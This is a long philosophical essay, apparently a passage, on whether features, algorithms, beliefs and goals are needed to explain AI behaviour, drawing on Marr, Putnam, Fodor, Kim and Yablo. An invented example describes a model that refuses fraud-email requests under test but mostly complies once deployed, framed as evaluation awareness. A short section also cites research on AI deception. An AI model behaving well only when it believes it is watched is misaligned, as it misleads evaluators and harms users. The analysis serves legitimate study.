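# Whether intermediate-level concepts are needed to explain and evaluate AI system behaviour

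## What the question is, and the levels at which an AI system can be described

People can describe an AI system at several levels. A component-level account describes a neural network by its weights and the values its neurons and attention heads take on a given input. A behavioural description records which outputs follow which inputs and makes no claim about what happens in between. Much of what researchers and journalists say about AI systems fits neither level, such as that a model recognised a face, carried a digit, believed its user was a child, wanted to finish a task or adopted the character of a villain. These descriptions use intermediate-level concepts, which include features, algorithms, beliefs, goals and personas (coherent sets of character traits that a language model can enact). They abstract from particular components but still include a claim about what organises the behaviour.

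Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether explaining and evaluating AI systems requires intermediate-level concepts, or whether these concepts only stand in for a component-level account that could replace them. Before language models existed, psychologists and neuroscientists had the same dispute about the brain, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What a language model computes

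A language model is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform each token's vector separately. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related content as it passes through the layers.

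The model computes with two kinds of numbers. The weights are multipliers set by training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are the values the model computes from a particular input, so they change with every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly released Chinese models, reports that the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about a hundred billion arithmetic operations.

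After the last layer the model has a score z for each token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At T = 1, a token whose score is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A reply often takes a few hundred such samples, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next.

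### Why the numbers do not settle the matter

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, and still fail to predict from them what a trained model can do. If someone asks why a model refused a request, they could be given the full record, a hundred billion products and sums per token ending in a high score for "Sorry". That record is true and complete, and the questioner can also experiment by changing a word in the prompt and running the model again to see whether it still refuses. But the record doesn't show which prompts lead to refusal for the same reason and which for different reasons, and that is usually what someone asking "why did it do that?" wants to know.

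David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, found the same gap in the neuroscience of the 1970s. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he wrote that someone who records single elements of an ordinary computer will probably not discover what each one does. He also argued that physiologists who found a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother, would know that it exists, but not why, or how the brain could build it from the outputs of known cells. He thought that people who really knew the answers could program them on a computer. That test works less well for language models, because anyone can copy the weights and get the ability without understanding it.

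*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that a person explaining a remark gives reasons at the level of content and leaves out the neurons, and that a language model also gives reasons of this kind when asked why it said something. But the model produces its explanation by further next-token prediction, without transparent access to its own mechanism. If it explains a refusal, for example, that explanation is another output that needs explaining, and it may or may not match the computation behind the refusal.

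### One behaviour, four descriptions

In an invented example, a company tests a language model before release by asking it for fraudulent emails that imitate a bank. The model refuses 980 of 1,000 test prompts. After release, it refuses 200 of 1,000 similar requests sampled from customers. The test prompts are neatly laid out with numbered instructions, while the customers' requests are loosely written.

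**Output rates.** The model refuses 98% of such requests in the test and 20% outside it. An analyst can use these rates to forecast how many of the next thousand requests from either source the model will refuse, and to estimate how many fraudulent emails it will write next month. The analyst can't use them to predict refusals in a test with a different layout, or for a customer who numbers her instructions, because the rates don't show which difference between the two groups of requests affects refusal.

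On one test prompt, the score for "Sorry" ends 3 above the score for "Sure", so refusal is about twenty times as likely as compliance. On one customer's request, it ends 3 below. The component-level account traces both results back through every layer to the input. An engineer can use it to calculate the exact probabilities for any prompt and any change to the weights, but can forecast the result for a new prompt only by running it.

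**Features and algorithm.** Researchers who study the model's activations find that it represents two properties, "this text is laid out like an exam" and "this is a request for fraud". The word feature can mean either the represented property or the internal pattern that represents it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines features as interpretable attributes encoded in the activations, which is close to the first sense, whereas He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the word for the neural representations themselves. In the invented model the two patterns feed a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. This circuit raises the score of "Sorry" only when both patterns are active. (A circuit from a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from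 Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.)

Two tools, probes and steering, help to check such a story. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives parts of speech, sentiment and factual entities as typical targets. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on unambiguous examples. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether the model uses it. Steering can help test this: the researcher adds or subtracts a direction in the activations and watches whether the behaviour changes. If the story about the invented model is right, subtracting the exam-layout direction on a test prompt should remove the refusal, and adding it to a customer's request should produce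 one. The model should also refuse a customer who numbers her instructions, without any intervention.

**Belief and goal.** We can also describe the model as believing that it is being tested and wanting to pass. (Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".) This description applies even to prompts that look nothing like an exam. It predicts that the model will refuse if a customer mentions that auditors will grade the conversation, and comply if a test prompt includes a convincing note that nobody will check the answer. The prediction extends to other subjects, such as weapons or medical advice, wherever the model could work out what the examiner wants. It covers more cases than the explanation based on layout, but it is much vaguer and gives no percentages.

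Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, note that explanations at different levels tend to complement each other, while rival explanations at the same level tend to exclude each other. A lightning strike and a discarded match compete to explain a bushfire, but neither competes with climate change. In the invented case, the arithmetic is compatible with the other explanations, but the layout circuit and the belief, as stated, conflict. The remark about auditors comes without any exam layout, so the circuit explanation predicts that the system will comply, while the belief explanation predicts that it will refuse. The company could test this by adding the remark. If the remark changed nothing, "believes that someone is testing it" would have described only a layout detector. If the system refused, the researchers would have to look for a broader feature that both cues activate,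 and they might then disagree about whether that feature replaced the belief as an explanation or was the belief itself.

### Marr's three levels

Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answers at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as an example.

The computational level describes what the device does and why. The cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. They expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't change the total, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. Despite its name, this level is the most abstract of the three and leaves out the steps of the calculation.

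Those steps belong to the algorithmic level, which covers how numbers are represented and the procedure for combining them. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure is to add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The implementational level covers the physical system that performs the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register full of transistors. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

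Marr thought that the levels constrain one another only loosely and that some phenomena belong mainly to one of them. Physical mechanism explains the afterimage from staring at a light bulb. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, has to mention the two possible three-dimensional shapes. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) restates the comparison by saying that aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how.

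The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, with a separate level for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the basic components. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would compute it with a different algorithm from an engineer with a laser and photographic plates.

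He and colleagues apply the later scheme to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, they ask what function the deception serves and what would count as lying for such a system. At the algorithmic level, they ask how a model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive. At the implementational level, they ask which layers, units and attention heads carry out the deception. They report that much of the existing research had concentrated on implementation and that the computational level remained relatively unexplored.

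### Where features and circuits belong

Researchers who use Marr's scheme place the same objects at different levels. Keller and Eisenmann assign single neurons to the implementational level and circuits to the algorithmic level, but He and colleagues assign circuit studies to the implementational level. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) also places circuits there, treating neurons, circuits and modules as different abstractions within the implementational level. A circuit would sit roughly at the level of adders and memories that Marr discarded, which may partly explain the disagreement.

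There is a similar disagreement about how abstract the explanations in mechanistic interpretability are. This research explains a trained network by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* says it seeks a "low-level, causal explanation" and compares it to decompiling a program's binary into readable code. But readable code is more abstract than the binary, so the comparison suggests a higher-level explanation. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as an attempt to abstract a network into an interpretable surrogate, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) counts circuits, feature directions and even activation patterns as "geometric abstractions".

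Weights, neurons, attention heads and raw activations belong to the component-level account. Features and circuits are intermediate-level concepts, because to call something a feature or a circuit is to claim that it represents or computes something in particular. A list of forty attention heads whose removal stops the invented model from refusing is a component-level finding, while the claim that those heads detect exam layout is an intermediate-level claim. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a component that affects the behaviour without specifying what it does.

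Features and beliefs are therefore both intermediate-level concepts, though they differ greatly in other ways. Someone could accept that engineers need the concept of features and still think that all talk of a model's beliefs explains nothing.

These levels are not defined by size. A layer is bigger than a neuron, but attributing a behaviour to layer 30 explains no more than attributing it to neuron 4,012. A feature can spread over thousands of neurons that also help represent other things, so it is not a larger component in the way a layer is. Vilas and colleagues treat physical scale, degree of abstraction and Marr's levels as independent of one another, and one can ask all three of Marr's questions about a single attention head. Leaving out detail is not enough either. Robertson and Wilson remark that dropping decimal places from a description makes it coarser but adds no insight. *DeepSeek-V4*,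 for example, reports storing many of the model's weights at four-bit precision, and this rounding makes the model cheaper to run but no easier to understand.

### Three claims of need

Someone who says that AI research needs intermediate-level concepts may be making a practical, an explanatory or an evaluative claim.

The practical claim is that people need intermediate-level concepts. Nobody can read a hundred billion sums per token, let alone compare them across a thousand prompts. This need depends on the limits of human readers as much as on the model, and it might shrink if people built better tools for working with the component-level account.

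The explanatory claim is that even a mind with unlimited memory and speed would miss something without these concepts. Such a mind might know every weight of the invented model and how likely the model is to refuse every possible prompt, yet never have noticed that refusals correlate with exam layout. A defender of the claim would say that this mind can predict the behaviour but can't yet explain it. An opponent would reply that the mind could work out the pattern at any time, so the pattern only summarises what it already knows.

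Arguments for higher-level explanation often support one of these claims and not the other. Robertson and Wilson list the merits that philosophers find in such explanations: they are easier to compute with, more proportionate to what they explain (roughly, they include what made the difference and leave out the rest), deeper and more abstract. All of these except ease of computation, if they are real, would matter even to a mind without limits. Marr observes that nobody describes gas in a bottle with one equation per particle, which an opponent of the explanatory claim can attribute to human limits. He also gives an example that doesn't depend on those limits. The wiring of the retina's cells can explain how they behave, he writes, but understanding why each responds to a circular patch of the image also requires some mathematics of filtering.

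The evaluative claim is about the standards people use to judge AI systems. A rule that a model must not deceive its users refers to what the model represents as true and what it is trying to get the user to believe. Even the unlimited mind, which can see every output, would need to know what counts as deception to apply the rule. How often such concepts are needed depends on how people write their rules. A regulator could instead require a model to refuse 99% of fraud requests wherever they come from, and the invented model would fail without anyone mentioning a belief. A rule can also use a concept that fits no AI system, so its wording is not evidence that models have beliefs or goals.

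## Multiple realisability and the case for independent higher-level sciences, from 1961

Opponents of the explanatory claim think that lower-level details could replace higher-level concepts without loss. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel set out what such a replacement would require when one science takes over another's subject matter. Much of the later argument about whether neuroscience could replace psychology starts from his model. The best-known objection to the model is that mental states, like the adding procedure in Marr's cash register, are multiply realisable.

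### Nagel's model of reduction

Nagel treated a science as a body of laws. He held that a higher-level science reduces to a lower-level one if its laws follow logically from the lower-level laws. But psychologists' laws contain terms such as "pain" that don't appear in neuroscientists' laws about neurons, and nobody can deduce a conclusion about pain from premises that never mention it. Nagel therefore required extra premises, called bridge laws, that connect the terms of the two sciences. Weiskopf, in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, calls the requirement to connect the terms connectability and the requirement to deduce the laws derivability.

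Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example from the kitchen. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles up when they mix it with something sour. Their law has the form

(1) S₁x → S₂x

where S₁ stands for "is a mixture of baking soda and something sour" and S₂ for "bubbles up". Bridge laws link each term to a term of chemistry:

(2) S₁x ↔ P₁x and S₂x ↔ P₂x

Baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, sour things contain hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles is carbon dioxide. A law of chemistry then connects the chemical terms:

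(3) P₁x → P₂x, in this case NaHCO₃ + H⁺ → Na⁺ + H₂O + CO₂

The cooks' law follows from (2) and (3). The chemistry also gives the amount of gas, at most 44 grams from 84 grams of soda, which the cooks' law leaves out. After the reduction we still accept that baking soda exists, and we now know what it is and why it behaves as cooks say. A neuroscientist who reduced psychology in this way would likewise accept that pain exists, but would identify it with a brain state.

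### Putnam's octopus and his peg

Hilary Putnam argued in "Psychological Predicates" (1967) that there is no such bridge law for pain. Anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state. Putnam concluded that no such state exists. Kim (1992) quotes the central passage of this argument in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*.

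His objection holds even if only one direction of the bridge law fails. Suppose that human pain is a state N of human neurons. To derive a law about what pain causes, one has to infer "x is in state N" from "x is in pain". An octopus that is in pain without being in state N blocks that inference, even if everything in state N is in pain.

Putnam proposed instead that a state counts as pain because of its role. Injury typically causes it, and it typically causes distress and attempts to escape. Philosophers call this view functionalism. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, trace its appeal to the computer, where the same program can run on different hardware. They also distinguish the possibility of multiple realisation from its actual occurrence. Contemporary analytic philosophers widely accept the possibility but still dispute particular cases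 reported across species.

Putnam's "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) makes an argument about explanation using a rigid board with two holes, one a 1-inch square and the other a circle 1 inch in diameter. A rigid cube with sides of 15/16 inch passes through the square hole but not the round one. The short geometrical explanation is that the cube's sides are less than an inch, so it fits the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the round hole. Tilting the cube before pushing it straight through doesn't help, because from any angle its outline covers at least the area of one face, 0.88 square inches, and the area of the round hole is 0.79.

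A wooden cube of that size contains roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms. In principle, a physicist could write down the position and velocity of each one, do the same for the board, and derive that the cube's atoms can pass through one region of the board but not the other. Putnam thought this derivation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it obscures the geometry with facts that make no difference.

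The derivation adds to the geometrical explanation, which assumes that the peg and board are rigid. From the forces between the atoms, the physicist could work out why they are rigid, how hard someone would have to push before the peg splintered, and how much damp would make the wood swell until it stuck in the square hole too. But the derivation covers one wooden peg, and a steel peg would need a new one. Neither derivation would show that the widths are the facts that matter. An unlimited mind could compare the derivations for every possible peg and notice the widths, but it would then have found the geometrical explanation, not replaced it.

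Only part of Putnam's argument depends on multiple realisability. If every peg were made of the same oak, whether a peg fit a hole would still depend on their widths. The geometrical explanation would lose only the advantage of covering many materials.

### Fodor on money

Jerry Fodor turned Putnam's objection into a general account of the special sciences, his term for the sciences other than physics. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) accepts token physicalism, the view that every event that any science describes is a physical event. He rejects reductionism, which adds that every kind of event in a special science corresponds to a kind in physics. He thinks many physiological psychologists believe in reduction only because they have confused it with token physicalism.

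He uses "kind", or "natural kind", to mean roughly a class of things that figures in a science's laws. Many classes don't figure in any science's laws, such as the class of objects that have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower.

His main example is Gresham's law, which is usually put as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people hoard the better coin and spend the worse one. Suppose that the law is true. Every monetary exchange is also a physical event, so physics has some description of it. But some people pay in strings of wampum (shell beads), some in dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description of all of them would have to be a list joined by "or", for which logicians write "∨":

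(4) Sx ↔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Fodor doubts that any law of physics concerns things that are either beads or banknotes or signatures. A bridge law would also have to hold for every form of money that people could invent, including those they never will. He imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until the end of history and lists every exchange that took place. The list would be correct, but nothing would follow from it about exchanges that could have happened but didn't.

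A reductionist can reply that the list is good enough. Each physical realiser of the cause leads, by some law of physics, to a physical realiser of the effect. Joining these laws with "or" gives a true statement in purely physical terms that covers everything Gresham's law covers. Fodor answers that joining laws with "or" doesn't produce a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But he denies that it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat, although the statement is true. His answer depends on his notion of a kind, which he admits is circular because he explains kinds by laws and counts a statement as a law only if it concerns kinds.

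He also offers two advantages of giving up strict bridge laws. One is that doing so allows for exceptions to the laws of special sciences, such as when people spend their good coins. In Nagel's model, if the bridge laws and the laws of physics hold without exception, the laws of economics must too. On Fodor's looser model, an exception occurs when some physical realiser of the cause fails to lead to any realiser of the effect, and physics can explain why. Economists could remove the exceptions by distinguishing as many kinds of money as there are materials, but they would then have no general laws about money.

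The other advantage concerns why special sciences exist. If reductionism were true, we would do psychology instead of neurology only because neurons are small and hidden. Fodor thinks we would need psychology even if brains were on the outside. The classes psychologists can generalise about cut across the classes neurologists recognise, and he takes this to be a fact about the world, not about human eyesight. His case therefore supports the explanatory claim without relying on the practical one.

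Fodor's argument already drew on computers, since a machine that satisfied psychology's descriptions would have no neurons. He remarked that progress in computer simulation could therefore refute the reductionist's unity of science, and that nobody had meant it to be refutable by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs.

### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realisability for the sake of argument and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He compared pain with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with dissimilar molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. Each was a piece of green jade, but together they give no reason to expect the next piece of nephrite to be green.

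Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if observed cases support it for unobserved ones. Kim argues that "all jade is green" isn't projectible, because it combines two laws about unlike things. If generalisations about every class formed with "or" were projectible, evidence would be far too easy to get. Green emeralds, for example, are also green members of the class "emeralds or rubies", so observing enough of them would support "all emeralds and rubies are green", and therefore "all rubies are green". Joining kinds with "or" is harmless when they are alike in the relevant way, as African emeralds and other emeralds are.

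Kim then supposes that pain is realised by one state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. According to Fodor, the list of these states is too mixed to appear in a law. But as a matter of law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the listed states, so Kim asks why pain isn't just as unfit for laws. If the list is fit for laws, it can serve in a bridge law, and the reduction succeeds. Otherwise, there is no general science of pain, only separate sciences of human pain, reptile pain and so on. For example, suppose psychologists have confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. That holds because of how human brains are wired, and Kim sees no reason to expect it of Martians with different wiring.

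He argues for this from the premise that sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers. If a physical state realises someone's pain on some occasion, that pain can cause only what the physical state can cause. (In the causal exclusion argument, Kim asks what is then left for the mental state to do.) Pains with different realisers have different causal powers, so they belong to different scientific kinds.

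Kim doesn't conclude that psychology is like alchemy. He thinks it reduces locally. In place of one bridge law for all creatures, there is one for each type of physical structure:

S → (M ↔ P)

In a creature of structure S, mental state M occurs exactly when physical state P does. A critic may object that even a species is too broad to count as one structure, since people's brains differ and change with age and injury. Kim answers that the structures can be as narrow as necessary. He concedes that if each covered only a few individuals, looking for the neural basis of mental states might not be worthwhile. The reduction would then exist in principle but be of no use to a psychologist.

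Ned Block objects that local reduction doesn't tell us what dog pain and human pain have in common that makes them both pain. Kim replies that they have the same role, which is all a functionalist can offer too. He suggests that our shared concept of pain may not pick out a single property in nature. Millikan also thinks that functionally defined kinds would divide psychology into separate sciences for humans, apes, Martians and robots.

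### Replies to Kim

In a sequel, *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, Fodor (1997) denied that pain is like jade. To be jade is just to be jadeite or nephrite, but anything that played the right role could realise pain. Pain is therefore not the same property as any list of its realisers, and the fact that such a list can't figure in scientific laws doesn't show that pain can't. Whether psychological generalisations hold across different realisers is a question for experiment, and Fodor thought the success of the special sciences showed that they often do.

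A remaining puzzle is why different mechanisms keep producing the same regularities. Fodor asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?", and admitted he had no answer. In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) argues that Fodor's view is implausible if it makes the laws of the special sciences metaphysically independent of the laws of physics.

Temperature is a better test of Kim's argument than Martians, because its different realisations are real. In a gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. An empty oven has a temperature too, even with all the air pumped out, because it is full of radiation, and radiation has no molecules. Kim's position suggests two local sciences. But heat flows from the hotter body to the colder whether the bodies are gas or radiation, and physicists can say why. For both, temperature measures how the system's entropy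 S changes with its energy E:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

So a mixed list of realisers doesn't by itself make a higher-level concept unfit for laws. But Kim is right that people need a reason to extend a generalisation from one realiser to another. For temperature, the reason is the relation between entropy and energy, and for the peg, it is the widths of the peg and the hole. Nobody has a comparable reason for the greenness of jade. There may be one for pain, since animals that didn't avoid injury would have left fewer descendants. But natural selection would make pains alike only in the respects that helped animals to survive, which might not include a tendency to anxiety.

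Elliott Sober (1999) attacked the argument from a different side in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. He takes reductionism to claim that physics can explain both every individual occurrence that a special science can explain and every law of a higher-level science. Neither claim implies that the physical explanation is better. Putnam may find the particle-level account of the peg tedious, but it still explains why this peg went through. He also sees no reason why a derivation should fail to explain a law merely because it contains the word "or" many times.

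Sober grants that the higher-level explanation has the merit of unifying many cases, while the lower-level explanation has the merit of depth, because it shows how each case comes about. He holds that no objective rule ranks either merit above the other, and that people choose between them according to their interests. This counts equally against Putnam's view that the geometrical explanation is simply superior and the reductionist view that it is dispensable. An unlimited mind that wanted unity would still have to form concepts such as money and width. The explanatory claim therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that someone without higher-level concepts lacks one kind of understanding, and how much that matters depends on what they want to understand.

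Ross objects that Sober's causal setup leaves out important aspects of multiple realisability, which Ross links to a kind of causal complexity that is common in biology and does cause problems for reductive explanation. One example would be a disease caused by different mutations in different patients. A doctor can't tell from a complete account of one patient's mutation what the patients have in common, or whether a drug that helps one will help another.

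Most philosophers of explanation agree with Putnam and Fodor at least that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level, which Robertson and Wilson report has gradually become the orthodox view.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Philosophers usually take multiple realisability to make psychology autonomous, or independent of neuroscience. McGrath and Russin argue that "autonomy" covers two claims. Ontological autonomy is the claim that kinds of mental state are not identical with kinds of brain state, and methodological autonomy is the claim that researchers can and must study the mind without studying how the brain implements it. They think multiple realisability supports ontological autonomy but has no bearing on methodological autonomy.

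McGrath and Russin compare cognitive scientists to someone who has never heard of chess and has to infer the rules from watching games. People play chess with wooden pieces, on a computer screen or with coconuts in the sand. A pawn is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, not because of any physical property. A student of strategy who already knows the rules can therefore ignore the wood. Someone trying to infer the rules would be foolish to ignore it, because the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. The clue is no worse because coconuts might not offer it.

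Weiskopf describes an experiment in which brain data served as a clue of this kind. Psychologists had two models of how people sort things into categories. In the prototype model, people compare a new item with a typical member of the category. In the exemplar model, they compare it with particular members they remember. Both models fitted people's answers equally well. In 2013, Mack, Preston and Love scanned people's brains while they sorted items, and compared the activity with each model's predictions of how closely each item would match what was stored in memory. Many participants seemed to use remembered examples, while a substantial minority seemed to use prototypes or a mixture. The brain data helped psychologists distinguish between the two models, which counts against methodological autonomy, the view that psychologists must leave the brain out.

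In his 1974 paper, Fodor claimed less methodological autonomy for the special sciences than the paper's reputation suggests. He wrote that the point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of these sciences, and he expected lower-level sciences to explain exceptions to those laws. But he thought that neurologists who could see every neuron would still need psychology to know what to look for.

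### The "mere implementation" charge

According to McGrath and Russin, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the stronger claim in a 1988 attack on neural networks. Some researchers at the time hoped that networks would replace the older theory that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that networks offer, at best, a "mere implementation" of a symbolic system. If so, a psychologist can ignore them however well they perform, just as a chess strategist can ignore what the pieces are made of.

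McGrath and Russin accept part of this. A neural network can approximate practically any function, including one that a symbolic theory specifies. If a language model produces good sentences because it has learned to represent grammatical structure, its success is evidence for theories of grammar. But linguists could still learn from the model by asking which grammatical operations it uses, what kind of structure it represents, and whether it needed any built-in bias to learn them. The answers might lead them to change their theory.

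McGrath and Russin find an ambiguity in the word "implementation". In the strict sense, someone specifies every rule and then builds a system that follows them. A device that departs from the rules of chess is playing another game, so studying it gives no reason to revise the rules. Psychologists rarely have such a specification, so they use the word more loosely. When they say that a network implements "executive function" or "compositionality" (roughly, building complex representations out of simpler ones), they leave much of the detail open, and the network may work in ways they didn't expect. On this reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn use the loose sense to classify networks as implementations and then the strict sense to call them uninformative. Psychologists would have even more reason to study a network that departs from the symbolic theory if, as a defender could argue, it is a rival to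 the theory and not an implementation of it.

In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale used the same inference to argue against multiple realisation. If mental states were multiply realised, they argued, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, but it has plainly helped psychologists to understand vision. McGrath and Russin agree that neuroscience has helped, but deny that multiple realisation would make it irrelevant, since people can learn the rules of chess from wooden pieces even though the game could also be played with coconuts.

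Bechtel and Mundale also argued that brain states seem to vary so much between species only because philosophers describe them purely by their chemistry. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, and by that standard different animals may share a brain state. McGrath and Russin reply that artificial networks make this argument hard to maintain, because one would have to identify brain areas by function alone to say that a network shares a brain state with a person. Identity theorists could then still say that executive function is activity in the prefrontal cortex, but a "prefrontal cortex" could be made of silicon, so they would in effect have accepted multiple realisability.

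### How far the distinction holds

As a point of logic, McGrath and Russin are right about methodological autonomy, because the number of systems that could realise a state doesn't determine whether studying one of them is informative. But their definition combines "can" with "must", and the evidence for the two differs. The categorisation study counts against "must". Weiskopf supports "can" by citing models of attention and memory that contain filters, channels and stores. Psychologists have not abandoned these models, although many of their parts correspond to no distinct part of the brain.

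The chess example also makes implementation look more helpful than it may be. Chess makers shape pawns alike so that players can tell them from bishops, but the parts of a brain or a trained network aren't shaped to help an observer identify them. Psychologists distinguish memory for general facts, particular events and one's own life, and they once expected to find a separate brain region for each. Brain imaging by Burianova and colleagues showed instead that retrieving all three involves a common network, which includes the left hippocampus. Some researchers take this as a sign that the three are not separate kinds of memory. Others suspect that the brain reuses the same parts for different jobs, in which case location is a poor clue to function. McGrath and Russin allow for this difficulty by saying that the value of implementation depends on whether researchers can interpret it in higher-level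 terms.

The memory case also weakens the separation between the two kinds of autonomy. If imaging can be evidence that three psychological kinds are really one, then whether those kinds exist depends partly on what neuroscientists find. Jade similarly stopped being classed as a single mineral when people examined its composition. McGrath and Russin think ontological autonomy clearly follows from multiple realisability, if one grants that a mental kind can't be identical with a mixed list of physical kinds. Kim challenges their use of that premise, because if such a list is unfit to be a kind, a mental state that always occurs along with it may be unfit too. Defenders of autonomy have to reply that the mental kind supports generalisations across its realisers, as temperature does, and they have to show this separately for each concept.

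The distinction also doesn't settle whether higher-level explanations are replaceable. Weiskopf uses "methodological reductionism" for the view that psychological explanations are stopgaps until neuroscience can replace them, which is a claim about explanation, not about where to look for evidence. An observer who has worked out the rules of chess from the shapes of the pieces can explain a checkmate without mentioning what the pieces are made of. Similarly, researchers might need a network's activations to discover that it detects exam layout, and then leave them out when explaining its refusals. Kim's worry would still apply to the next network, which might refuse the same prompts for another reason. But researchers can train two networks on the same task and compare them, whereas they can't study hypothetical Martians.

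## Causal tests for choosing a level of description, from 1992

Kim and Fodor disagreed about whether a higher-level state such as pain can figure in scientific laws. Kim also argued that such a state causes nothing. If he is right, this is a more serious problem for higher-level explanations, because most explanations of behaviour cite causes. Philosophers who answered him proposed tests to decide which description of a cause is the right one. AI researchers have since developed related tests that they can run on a network.

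### The exclusion argument

Suppose that a woman decides to raise her arm, and her arm goes up. Kim concludes that her decision did not cause this. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. The decision supervenes on her brain state, which means that she could not have decided differently without some physical difference.
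2. The decision is not identical to that brain state, because other brain states could have realised it.
3. Some physical state is causally sufficient for the arm's going up, and it is plausibly that same brain state.
4. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes the effect.
5. So the decision did not cause the arm to go up.

Philosophers call step 4 the exclusion principle. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, shows its appeal with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. Twelve-year-old Douglas stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up, and the courthouse clock booms. The clock's cogwheels already guaranteed the boom, so his order had nothing to do with it. By the same reasoning, his decision to point at the sun had nothing to do with his finger moving, because physical events in his body guaranteed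 that movement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this argument the leading objection to the view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause.

Step 2 is multiple realisability, which Putnam and Fodor used to protect psychology but which is now a premise in an argument that mental states cause nothing. The same argument can be made about features of neural networks. In the invented model that refuses fraud requests only when they look like an exam, the activations in one layer, together with the weights after it, are enough to produce the high score for "Sorry". The exam-layout feature supervenes on those activations, so by step 4 it causes nothing.

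But the argument doesn't favour neurons over features. Voltages in a chip realise each activation, and another chip could realise the same activation differently. If the exclusion principle implies that the feature has no effects, it implies the same about the activation. Anyone who uses it to defend a component-level account has to explain why it rules out features but not activations.

### Proportionality

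Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Woodward retells his main example in *Proportionality* (2021). Someone has trained a pigeon, Sophie, to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo claims that the target's being red caused her to peck, and that its being scarlet did not, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" would be too general, since she ignores blue targets.

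Yablo later defined this more exactly. One possible cause x screens off another, y, from an effect e if e would still have occurred had x occurred without y. He then requires that

c causes e only if (i) no part of c screens off c from e, and (ii) c screens off whatever it is part of.

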